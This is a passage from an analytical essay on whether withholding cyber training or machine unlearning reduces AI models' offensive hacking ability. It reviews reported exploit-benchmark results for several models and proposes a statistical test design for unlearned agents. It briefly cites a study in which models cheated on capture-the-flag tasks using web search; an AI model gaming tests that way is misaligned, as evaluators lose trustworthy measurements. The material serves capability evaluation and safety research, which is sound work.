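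An attacker may not get ten attempts. Someone analyzing a downloaded program can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a defender may notice the intrusion and block it. When attempts are limited, the single-attempt figures are the better guide, and a modest loss of knowledge hinders the attacker more.

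## What happened when developers held back cyber training

Zhuo and colleagues made an open-weight model better at attacks by training it on a few hundred successful ones. In 2026 Anthropic tried something like the opposite with some of its Claude models and published detailed results on how well they attack. These models are far more capable than Zephyr-7B, so they have real hands-on attack ability to lose.

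Anthropic sells its Opus and Sonnet models to the general public and reserves its Mythos models for a few trusted partners. Anthropic says Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards that make it suitable for general use.

### What Anthropic disclosed about the training

When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to reduce them more than its other abilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method, which could have been filtering security texts out of the training data, leaving out attack exercises, penalizing the model for completing attacks, or unlearning. The word "experimented" also leaves open whether the efforts worked.

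A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated July 24, that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 in similar terms.

"Tasks" presumably means exercises in which the model attempts an attack and is rewarded for success. The card describes the training data only broadly, as a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. It mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents, but not removing security texts, so Opus 5 was probably trained on many of them. The model also learned to program, which includes finding and fixing bugs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

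### Opus 4.7 and its neighbors

Anthropic announced that it had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber ability, so comparing it with Opus 4.6 is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. The launch chart includes one cyber benchmark, CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The score on BrowseComp, a web-search test, fell further, from 83.7% to 79.3%, although the announcement mentions no attempt to reduce search ability.

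The reduction may have worked even though the score stayed flat. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, and cyber ability tends to rise with coding ability, so Opus 4.7 might have scored higher without the reduction. A higher score was possible, since Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction to settle the question.

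Opus 4.7 remained a capable attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several of them expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. According to gentic.news, Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%.

Opus 4.8 followed six weeks later. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz judged it better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's test of exploiting the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 made at least partial progress in 15.2% of trials, according to the summary page *Firefox 147*. Opus 4.8 did so in 68.8%. The figures come from different rounds of testing, so changed settings could explain some of the rise.

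### How Opus 5 performed

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with other Claude models on several hands-on tests.

- **OSS-Fuzz** uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. With no hints about what is wrong, the model has to find a flaw and develop it. A crash that corrupts memory earns 0.2 points, and taking control of what the program executes next earns the full 1.0.
- **Firefox 147** starts from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in that version of the browser. The model has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret, with five trials per group. It attacks Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that surrounds it in the real browser.
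- **ExploitBench** covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the patch for each flaw and has to exploit the unpatched version, with V8's own defenses switched on.
- **CyScenarioBench**, from the security company Irregular, requires a model to carry out attacks with many dependent stages on simulated networks. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

The table combines results from the Opus 5 card with those that Anthropic later published for Mythos 5.1.

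| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with full score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 98.0% or more |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
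| CyScenarioBench, solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | – |

Anthropic switched off its safeguards for all these tests, so the results show what the models can do without filters. In most products, when a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. The filters fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, and the company concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. On the Firefox test, that would lower the score from 98.0% to about 8.8% without any change to the stronger model's weights.

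### Finding flaws and exploiting them

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but earned the full score on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good at identifying vulnerabilities but weaker at developing exploits. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presented the gap as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

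That explanation is plausible. Looking for mistakes in code takes much of the same skill as finding a security flaw, but ordinary software work gives little practice in the more specialized skill of turning memory corruption into control of a program.

But models also got much better at building exploits without deliberate cyber training. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the success rate on Firefox rose from 8.8% to 52.4%, and the number of full exploits on ExploitBench from 2 to 99. Exploit building lagged only relative to Mythos 5. According to The Decoder, AISI also sees the recent gains in cyber capability as a byproduct of broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

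The near tie in finding flaws may be partly due to the test. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all score between 78.7% and 80.0%, although they differ a good deal in exploit building. If the targets they miss are almost impossible, the test can't distinguish strong models. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes a similar problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which looked alike on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum but differed widely on newer ones.

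Partial credit on Firefox requires control of a processor register, an early stage of exploitation, so the partial scores show that Opus 5 usually starts an exploit successfully but finishes fewer. Anthropic treats these scores as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws, which is doubtful because the model is given the crashes at the start.

A modest loss of reliability could produce that pattern. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish about 90% of its attempts. At 94% per step, it will finish about 54%. Those totals are close to the Firefox results for Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The ExploitBench results also fit this explanation. When the testers prompted the models to keep trying, Opus 5 reached an average of 10.1 of the 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit, against 10.8 for Mythos 5. Over all runs, Opus 5 completed a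 quarter fewer exploits. It may therefore make slightly more mistakes throughout, rather than lack any particular exploit skill.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. Opus 5 produced 31% as many full successes as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox and 75% as many on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, where models try to exploit known flaws in a wider range of software, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 approached Mythos 5's performance when both had two hours per flaw.

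AISI found no clear gap between early versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 when it tested them on simulated networks. On "The Last Ones", a company network where an attack takes 32 steps, Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic defenses, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, but Opus 5 got further on average.

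These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may have less need to build a difficult new exploit. They also have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it is inside, so leaving cyber tasks out of training evidently did not prevent this.

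Opus 5 also does well against other companies' models. *BB Arena*, a benchmark from a company that sells security training data, gives agents 100 web security challenges without source code or hints. In November 2026 Opus 5 led the models tested with 22 solved, one more than Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A lead of one challenge means little, but Opus 5 did at least as well as the other models without deliberate cyber training.

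### Other explanations for the gap

A fair test of holding back cyber training would compare two models that differ only in that training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in many other ways, and it isn't clear that their cyber training differed. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security capabilities either. If the same was true of Mythos 5, something else must explain why it is better at building exploits.

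In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes Opus 5's weakness in offensive cyber work partly to Anthropic avoiding cyber training. Model size could be another cause. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests that it may be smaller.

A difference in general ability is a less likely explanation. Anthropic's index of overall capability, which combines many benchmarks, scores Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5, with widely overlapping margins of error. But the index may not measure some abilities that matter for exploits, such as keeping track of a long chain of dependent steps. General ability also can't be ruled out in the comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 is substantially stronger at almost everything.

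Differences in training text may also affect the scores. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, and the flaws in the Firefox test and ExploitBench are already public. More recent training text may include descriptions of some of these flaws, which would raise a model's score without making it better at attacking an unfamiliar program.

Some of the numbers are also less solid than they look:

- If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally likely to earn a full score on OSS-Fuzz, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would still occur about one time in 20.
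- The Firefox test has 250 trials but few easy flaws, and a model can choose which crash to develop. When Anthropic excluded the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview completed an exploit in only 4.4% of trials, though it made some progress in 85.2%. A high success rate may therefore depend heavily on two flaws.
- Opus 5 scored 33.7% on CyScenarioBench in July and 53.0% in September. The same model gained 19 points, more than the 13-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in July, presumably because the challenges or settings had changed.

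Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own models, and it designed the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 tests. In its ExploitGym runs, the model under test also judged whether its exploits used the intended flaw. Anthropic was preparing to sell Opus 5 widely, so it had a reason to welcome evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than the restricted Mythos 5. There is no sign that Anthropic distorted the results, and it published AISI's less convenient findings in the same card. But outside testers haven't reproduced the gap in exploit building by running both models on the same tests.

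### The next Opus model caught up

The gap between the Opus and Mythos models soon closed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Mimura's Japanese review of the release, *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開* (2026), reports that Opus 5.5 solved 67.6% of CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic again ran the tests with safeguards switched off.

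If Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 without cyber tasks, general improvement made up for the lack of practice within two months. If it included them, the result is not evidence about the effect of withholding practice. Either way, the weakness in Opus 5 gave Anthropic little lasting protection. Anthropic responded to Opus 5.5's stronger abilities by making its filters more cautious.

### Withholding practice and removing facts

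Unlearning is meant to remove facts from a model, whereas holding back cyber training leaves the facts in place and gives the model less practice using them. Opus 5 had presumably read about common exploit techniques, so its results don't show how well it would attack without that knowledge.

Withholding practice and unlearning should also affect test scores differently. A model that has read widely about security but never practiced attacking should do well on a knowledge test and worse on hands-on tasks. Unlearning lowers the knowledge score, but its effect on the solve rate is uncertain. So evidence that withholding practice makes exploit building lag behind other skills would not show that unlearning does the same. Opus 5's gains also don't show that unlearning would fail, since the model could combine its better general skills with knowledge it still had.

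Hands-on practice may also be easier to replace than an obscure fact. When a model writes a program, runs it and corrects the errors, it practices much of what an attacker does, and developers want their models to do more of this work. General programming won't teach a model a fact about one manufacturer's undocumented protocol.

Knowledge scores for these models would help separate the effects, but the system cards don't include any. All five capability evaluations in the Opus 5 card and all four in the Mythos 5.1 card are hands-on tests. The models' WMDP-Cyber scores might be too close to distinguish them anyway, because Keppler and colleagues found that the strongest models scored close to 100% on general security tests. If Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 got nearly the same score, the knowledge test would not have reflected the increase from 2 full exploits to 99.

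## Testing an unlearned model on hands-on tasks

The most direct way to test whether unlearning reduces a model's attack capability is to run the model on hands-on security tasks before and after removing its cyber knowledge. No published study appears to have done this, though a company may have done so privately. In a survey of unlearning for cyber defense that covers work up to mid-2026, Shankar and colleagues name four benchmarks as the basis of current evaluation. One is WMDP, and the other three test whether a model still produces facts about invented authors, facts about real people, or copyrighted text. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey that also covers agents, describes the agent studies as dealing with learned tool use and with information left in an agent's memory.

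The benchmark's purpose partly explains the gap. Li and colleagues wrote that the goal is to reduce question-answering accuracy on WMDP while keeping scores on other benchmarks steady, so a method that does this meets the field's usual standard. Researchers also keep using Zephyr-7B for convenience. Turani and colleagues chose it so they could reuse the results for rival methods from Li and colleagues' paper. But even researchers who wanted to measure hands-on ability would have had trouble doing so with a model this small.

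### Solve rates of small models

The table shows how often four open models solved capture-the-flag tasks in tests by Zhuo and colleagues, in percent.

| Model | High-school level (91 tasks) | University level (192 tasks) | Professional level, Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 68.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

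On the two harder sets, the smallest models already score close to zero, so unlearning can barely lower their scores. Qwen3-8B's 5.0% on Cybench is two tasks out of 40. If unlearning removed all of its attack ability, the count would fall from two to zero, which could easily be chance. Zephyr-7B is older than every model in the table and probably does worse. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), which introduced the university-level tasks, tested Llama and Mixtral models, and they solved none.

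The high-school tasks leave more room for scores to fall, since Qwen3-8B solved 38 of the 91. But with one attempt per task, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only a fall of about 19 percentage points or more, which is nearly half of the model's successes. Such easy tasks may also require few of the facts that unlearning removes.

Splitting tasks into steps gives weak models more chances to score. *CT0* (2026) introduces a four-billion-parameter security model and tests it on 171 Cybench subtasks. The model got 21.1% right, compared with 7.6% for Qwen3.5-4B, the general model it is based on. Even on subtasks, the general model scores close to zero, and short subtasks are more like exam questions than a whole attack is.

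Even a larger model may be too weak for a hands-on test to show whether unlearning reduced its ability. None of the four larger open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* took over a single practice machine, so unlearning couldn't have lowered their results. The strongest models, by contrast, now solve more than 80% of 33 whole Cybench challenges when allowed three attempts, according to *CT0*, so a model could lose some ability and still solve nearly all of them.

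A useful test requires a model that solves roughly half of the test's tasks before unlearning. Jin and colleagues have already applied RMU and NPO to suitable open-weight models, which have 26 billion or more parameters. Alternatively, researchers could give a small model practice at attacks before unlearning. Zhuo and colleagues used such practice to raise Qwen3-8B's score on the high-school tasks from 41.8% to 53.8%.

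### Unlearned agents outside cyber security

The closest existing experiment concerns personal data. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with seven to nine billion parameters to memorize details about invented people, such as their dates of birth. They applied 20 published unlearning methods to each model and ran the 60 resulting models as agents with three tools and up to six rounds per query.

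In 32 of the 60 cases the agent collapsed, which Yu and colleagues define as breaking down on at least half the queries. A breakdown usually means the model stops following the format that the surrounding software requires. Half of the collapsed agents broke down on every query. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are the least reliable, because that agent broke down on about half the queries even before unlearning.

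RMU's effect depended on the model. It raised the breakdown rate by 40.5 percentage points for the Llama agent and 1.5 for the Mistral-7B agent, but lowered it by 24.5 for the Qwen3.5-9B agent. A hands-on test of one unlearned model would therefore be weak evidence of how the same method affects another.

Yu and colleagues also gave some of the models a four-option test about the memorized details. After NPO, the Llama model got 95% right and its agent broke down on 31% of queries. After training to answer that it doesn't know, the model got the same score, but its agent broke down on 98% of queries.

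If this happened in a security test, the second agent would solve almost nothing, and someone looking only at the solve rate might conclude that unlearning had removed its ability to attack. In a related experiment that altered the model's activations, the broken agents often formed a sensible plan but then sent the search tool the placeholder "full name" from their instructions instead of an actual name, a fault that would also make an agent fail at ordinary office work.

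### Four models to compare

A before-and-after test should therefore include a third, equally damaged model alongside the original and the unlearned one. Researchers could make it by applying the same unlearning method to a programming subject unrelated to security, such as computer graphics. They would adjust the strength of the unlearning until this model did as badly as the unlearned one on ordinary coding tasks and sent as many malformed commands. Using the same settings for both would not be enough, because the damage is unpredictable, as K-Bench shows.

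The fourth model would be trained on data without security text, to show how an agent performs when it never had the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* made this kind of comparison in biology. The best candidates in cyber security are the filtered models that Roland and colleagues trained, but these have at most five billion parameters and would probably solve too few tasks.

K-Bench suggests a substitute that takes less compute. Yu and colleagues trained a reference model on everything except the details they wanted the others to forget. The Llama version scored 11% on the four-option test, whereas the unlearned models that kept their general abilities scored 95% to 98%. Security researchers could invent a network protocol, teach its weaknesses to one copy of a model but not another, and build tasks around it. If unlearning works, the first copy should then perform like the second. However, knowledge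 taught this briefly is easier to remove, so the result could make unlearning look more effective than it is.

### Four conditions

Each model should attempt the same tasks under four conditions:

- **No references.** The machine has the necessary tools but no manuals, help pages or internet connection.
- **Local documentation.** The agent can also read manuals and help pages for the installed software.
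- **Web access.** The agent can search the internet, with known solutions blocked.
- **Relearning.** Every model receives the same small amount of further training on security text, then works without references.

Evaluators have to test every model under every condition. Chen and colleagues ran their original model with and without tools, but Lin and colleagues never ran their original model with search, so their results are hard to interpret.

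Evaluators who give agents web access also need to check what the agents did. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), researchers gave 22 models web search for 23 Cybench tasks and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating. They excluded one set of runs because the model usually stopped within a few messages without using any tools. An unlearned model that gives up like this would seem harmless from its solve rate, although a different instruction might get it to attempt the tasks.

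To test relearning, researchers could reuse the 512-passage budget from Roland and colleagues' recovery test, which represents an attacker with limited means. The passages should not contain solutions to the test tasks. If the original model improves as much as the unlearned one, both models learned something new from the passages. If only the unlearned model improves, it probably still had the knowledge or could relearn it unusually fast. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by giving the same passages to the filtered model, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

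### Solve rate, attempts and cost

The solve rate in a single attempt is the main result, but an attacker may care more about the cost of each success. If attempts are independent and cost the same, lowering an agent's solve rate from 50% to 40% raises the average number of attempts per success from 2 to 2.5. Each success then costs 25% more, which would deter few attackers. A fall from 50% to 5% would multiply the cost by ten. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) scores security agents on cost as well as success, and averages three runs of each Cybench task before averaging across tasks. An unlearned agent may also use more rounds per attempt, so researchers should record the actual cost of every attempt, including failures.

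Every model should also do ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing a bug in a web application, under the same conditions. A multiple-choice test before and after unlearning would show whether the knowledge score had fallen as it usually does.

### What each view predicts

The first three prediction columns compare the unlearned model's solve rate with that of the equally damaged model, so that general damage doesn't count as lost knowledge. The last column compares the filtered model with the original.

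| View | No references | Documentation or web | After relearning | Filtered model, no references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning removes an ingredient of attack | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Unlearning hides knowledge | Lower or equal | Lower or equal | Equal | Lower |
| Attacks depend on general skill | Equal or slightly lower | Equal | Equal | Equal or slightly lower |

The second row covers the case where attacks require the knowledge. Without documentation, two outcomes are possible, because an agent might or might not be able to use what unlearning has hidden. Documentation might not help, since some unlearning methods also stop a model from using what it reads.

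Without the filtered model, the last two views are hard to tell apart when the unlearned agent does as well as the equally damaged one. It would help if security experts, before seeing any results, marked how many facts from the forget set each task requires. If those facts matter and are gone, the solve rate should fall most on tasks that require several of them, because small losses multiply. General damage should also lower the solve rate on unrelated tasks.

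The unlearned model might also do worse than the original without references but equally well with web access. That would mean the agent needed the removed facts but could look them up. Unlearning would then protect against an agent on an isolated machine but do little against one with a browser.

### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the original model solves 50% of its tasks and researchers want to detect a fall to 40%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With solve rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent attempts per model is

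$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Running Cybench's 40 tasks ten times each gives 400 attempts, which looks like enough. But a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so the later attempts add less information. For $T$ tasks with $k$ attempts each, the equivalent number of independent attempts is

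$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 400 attempts are worth about 73, and no amount of repetition can bring 40 tasks above 80.

Variants of a task have the same weakness. Zhuo and colleagues changed port numbers and file locations between runs, and Meta's 12 exploit-writing templates can each produce many variants with different memory layouts. These changes make it harder for a model to succeed by repeating a memorized answer, but the variants still share most of what makes the task easy or hard.

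Pairing by task recovers much of the lost precision. If both models attempt the same tasks, researchers can subtract one model's solve rate from the other's on each task, and most of the effect of the task's difficulty cancels out. Yu and colleagues used a paired test in K-Bench and fixed their statistical plan before running it. The number of tasks needed is then roughly

$$T = \frac{7.85\,(s^2 + w/k)}{d^2}$$

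Here $d$ is the average fall, $s$ is the standard deviation of the fall from task to task, and $w$ is the chance variation in single attempts, summed over the two models. When $\rho$ is 0.5, $w$ is about 0.245. The table assumes that $d$ is 10 percentage points and $s$ is 25 percentage points.

| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 | 242 |
| 3 | 114 | 342 |
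| 10 | 69 | 690 |
| Unlimited | 50 | – |

Even with unlimited repetition, 40 tasks are too few under these assumptions. Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck on its average result, but it can't show how the model would do on tasks outside the set. If unlearning worked as intended, performance would fall much more on some tasks than on others, because it would hardly change on tasks that don't require the removed facts.

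Zhuo and colleagues' three test sets contain 323 tasks, and their training collection has another 658, which gives researchers enough to choose from. They could pick the tasks that the original model solves about half the time in a trial run. They should then discard the trial results, since some of those successes will have been lucky.

Measuring whether documentation or relearning closes a gap requires more data because it compares two differences, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and about equal, detecting a 10-point recovery requires twice as many tasks, or 228 with three attempts at each. Testing four models under four conditions would require 10,944 attempts. At the 15-minute limit that Meta used, these would take at most 2,736 hours, which researchers can split across many machines. Leaving out the filtered model would reduce this to 8,208 attempts and 2,052 hours.
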